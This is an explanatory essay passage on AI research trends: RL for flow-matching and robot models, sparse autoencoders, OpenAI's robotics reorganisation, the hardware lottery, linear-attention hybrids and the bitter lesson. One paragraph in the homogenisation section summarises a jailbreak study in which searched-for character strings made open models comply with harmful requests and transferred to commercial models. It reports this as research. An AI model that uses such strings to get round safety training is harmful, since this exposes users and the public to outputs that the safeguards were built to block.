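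This method requires a model to assign probabilities to its outputs. Models that output discrete tokens already do this, but flow matching follows a fixed path once it has its starting noise. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) solved this for images by adding a little fresh noise at every step, which makes each step a random choice with a known probability. This raised Stable Diffusion 3.5's score from 0.63 to 0.95 on GenEval, which tests whether images contain what the prompt describes.

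For robots, *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) switched a version of OpenVLA back to discrete action tokens and rewarded it only for finishing a task. Starting from a single demonstration per task, reinforcement learning raised success on LIBERO's long tasks from about 17% to about 92%. These tasks were simulated, and a real robot takes much longer over each attempt and can break things.

### Interpretability tools

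A sparse autoencoder is a small network that helps researchers work out what a larger network's vectors represent. It rewrites a vector $x$ as a combination of a few features from a long learned list:

$$f = \max(0,\, W_e x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f, \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

The last term penalises active features, so most of the numbers in $f$ are zero. To interpret a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly. In 2024, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on vectors that Claude 3 Sonnet produced while processing text, and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that also responded to photographs of the bridge.

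Other researchers have since applied the method to CLIP's image encoder. The calculation stays the same, but people must interpret each feature by comparing image patches, which is harder when the patches have several things in common. Häon and colleagues (2025) used a related method on robot models to find directions linked to how fast and which way the robot moves. They checked their interpretation by strengthening those directions and watching how the robot moved.

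Sparse autoencoders only need vectors as input, so researchers can also apply them to networks other than Transformers. In 2024, Liv Gorton applied them to InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014. A shared architecture saves researchers some work when they transfer the method between models, but the transfer is possible without it.

### OpenAI's robotics team

OpenAI has closed two robotics teams, for nearly opposite reasons. The first, which trained a mechanical hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, closed in 2020. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, co-founder Wojciech Zaremba explains that OpenAI made enormous progress wherever it had plenty of data, but a lack of data was holding robotics back. OpenAI dissolved the second team in November 2026 because its general models had begun to control robots.

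The second team had been growing quickly. At the start of 2026, about 100 people were collecting robot data in three shifts at a San Francisco laboratory, according to 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026). In September, OpenAI was still advertising robotics jobs with base salaries of up to $500,000. OpenAI Robotics ended 166 days after chief executive Sam Altman publicly launched it, according to 宋's *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (2026).

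The researchers now report to Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, while the applied robotics and hardware staff have joined a product organisation under the company's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI told Shao that the change is meant to speed up its work on robots. At the start of the year, its researchers had expected to build robot models on its video generator, Sora, but GPT-6 Astra's results on robots changed that plan. They had chosen Sora because it had to learn something about physics to produce realistic scenes.

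OpenAI also needs to save money. Shao reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the most recent quarter, a funding round in progress and a possible stock market listing in early 2027. Altman had told staff in 2025 to abandon "side quests", and the company has since dropped Sora. Merging the team could save money even if robotics still needs specialists, so the reorganisation is only weak evidence that it doesn't. OpenAI still plans to demonstrate its own humanoid robot in 2027.

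Its competitors are still investing in specialised models. 宋 reports that Google DeepMind has released Gemini Robotics 2 and that the robot maker Figure plans to train its models on up to 100,000 graphics processors.

### Is robot learning coming to an end?

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder argues in more detail that robotics will follow language. After language researchers settled on the Transformer, architecture mostly received less attention than data, training objectives and scale. Researchers first trained models to imitate text from the web, then more carefully chosen text, and now use most of the training computation for reinforcement learning. Vedder places robot learning between the first two stages. Robotics laboratories already know how much scale and data quality matter, but they have nothing like the web to collect data from.

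Robots trained only by imitation are also unreliable. A common remedy is for a person to take over when the robot makes a mistake, and the correction becomes new training data. Nobody can do this for every new task, so Vedder expects the last research problem to be making reinforcement learning work for robots. The proposed solution is to copy real scenes into a conventional simulator, train the robot there, and transfer what it learns to the real world.

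Others doubt that general models can take over so completely. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, notes that companies on factory floors collect site-specific data that general datasets can't reproduce (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*). O'Shei adds that high scores in simulation often don't hold up in real use.

The disagreement is partly about who should do the work. Vedder says OpenAI pretrained Astra on first-person video and recordings of remotely controlled robots. Outsiders can't check this. If Vedder is right, even a general model needs robot data, and Tedrake's factories have some that OpenAI lacks. General models may also help specialists. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to build new simulated environments and training data, which Vedder's plan would require in large quantities.

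### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. One of her examples is a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, researchers did nearly the same with two processor cores and four graphics processors, which suited the idea better.

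The Transformer's success fits this argument well, because recurrent networks leave much of a graphics processor idle and researchers had few other chips to choose from. In 2022, Hogarth and Benaich found that papers used graphics processors 78 times as often as Google's TPU chips. Early success then makes a design harder to replace. *Should attention be all we need?* (2022) notes that Transformers dominate the leaderboards the field uses to measure progress, so a new design has to compete immediately with models that have been tuned for years.

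Hogarth and Benaich also found that every large language model they examined still used the original form of attention, despite many proposals for versions that need less computation. They said this was because the newer versions saved computation only on long inputs, added restrictions, and often ran no faster on a chip even though they used fewer operations.

### Hybrids of attention and recurrence

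Since then, developers have begun to replace some of the attention layers. One replacement is linear attention, which drops the exponential from the formula. The network can then add up keys and values as it goes, without waiting for later queries:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad n_t = n_{t-1} + k_t, \qquad o_t = \frac{q_t^{\top} S_t}{q_t^{\top} n_t}$$

After all three words of "dogs chase cats", linear attention gives (6.7, 3.3) for the query (2, 1), compared with (6.5, 3.5) from ordinary attention. $S$ contains four numbers in this example, however long the sentence is. Linear attention is therefore a recurrent network with a fixed-size summary, but chips can train it in parallel. State-space layers, like those in Mamba (2023), also keep a fixed-size summary.

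The old weakness of recurrent networks on long texts returns too, so most developers keep some full attention.

| Model | Developer | Released | Layers with full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba | AI21 Labs | March 2024 | 1 in 8 |
| MiniMax-01 | MiniMax | January 2025 | 1 in 8 |
| Qwen3-Next | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1 in 4 |
| Kimi Linear | Moonshot | October 2025 | 1 in 4 |
| MiniMax-M2 | MiniMax | October 2025 | All |

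A model with full attention in only a quarter of its layers stores about 75% fewer keys and values. Moonshot reported that Kimi Linear generated text up to six times faster with a million tokens of context.

MiniMax went back to full attention after trying a hybrid that used linear attention. It said the hybrid had fallen behind on multi-step reasoning at larger sizes, and that the software for running linear attention was less mature. The reasoning gap is a real weakness of the design, but the immature software is the kind of disadvantage Hooker describes, since it makes a method look worse than it is.

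These models show that the field does not have to use attention in every layer. But the hybrids still process tokens through a stack of similar layers, with feed-forward networks or experts in between, and are still trained mainly to predict the next token. Developers find it much easier to replace one operation within this design than to replace the whole design.

### When many systems share a flaw

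In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford warned of homogenisation, the growing dependence of many systems on a few pretrained models. Any system built on such a model can inherit its flaws. If an image encoder drops small lettering, for example, every late-fusion model that relies on it will have trouble reading signs, whichever language model it uses.

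The risk that one flaw affects many models comes mainly from shared weights and training data. In 2023, Zou and colleagues searched for strings of characters that made open models such as Vicuna comply with harmful requests, then tried the same strings on commercial models. The attack succeeded on GPT-3.5 in up to 88% of cases, but on Claude 2 in only about 2%. All of these models are Transformers, so the architecture can't explain the difference. Zou and colleagues suggested that the strings worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had been trained on conversations with ChatGPT.

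Limits of the design itself, such as the fixed number of layers, affect every Transformer, but they are easier to find because researchers can study them in a small model of their own.

### Who can afford to take part

The shared architecture makes it easier for researchers to enter a new field, since they can reuse code, hardware and often weights. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* reports that 80% of the models computer scientists adopted had openly available weights, and that 40% of the adopters customised them. The average model in computer science had 305 million parameters, small enough for a university to run.

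Companies now train most of the leading AI models. Hogarth and Benaich put academia's share of large-scale AI work at almost zero by 2022, and industry produced over 90% of notable models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The cause is that larger models perform better. This is also true of convolutional networks, so a different architecture would not by itself have kept universities competitive. But when all the fields use one architecture, the companies that can afford the largest version of it can lead in several fields at once.

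### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that exploit growing computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Building in that knowledge helps at first, but progress then slows and a simpler method based on search or learning does better. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

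Later vision research supports part of this argument. In 2019, Sutton counted convolution among the few assumptions that vision researchers still built in. A year later, the Vision Transformer dropped most of it and overtook the best convolutional networks. Those networks caught up when given similar computation, which suggests that scale mattered more than removing the assumption. Transfusion and most of the leading speech recognisers still use some convolution.

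It is unclear whether language models are an example of the bitter lesson, because they use enormous amounts of computation but learn from text that people wrote. Sutton himself questioned in a 2025 interview whether they are one.

Robotics has lacked data, and more computation helps only if it can produce useful experience, as it can in a simulator. OpenAI's first robotics team kept varying friction and the weight of objects in simulation until its mechanical hand could handle a real cube, as 宋 describes. Vedder now proposes simulation on a larger scale. But engineers write conventional simulators from their knowledge of physics. If Vedder's plan succeeds, it will support Sutton's claim about learning at scale, but it will still depend on the kind of expert knowledge that Sutton expects such learning to outperform.
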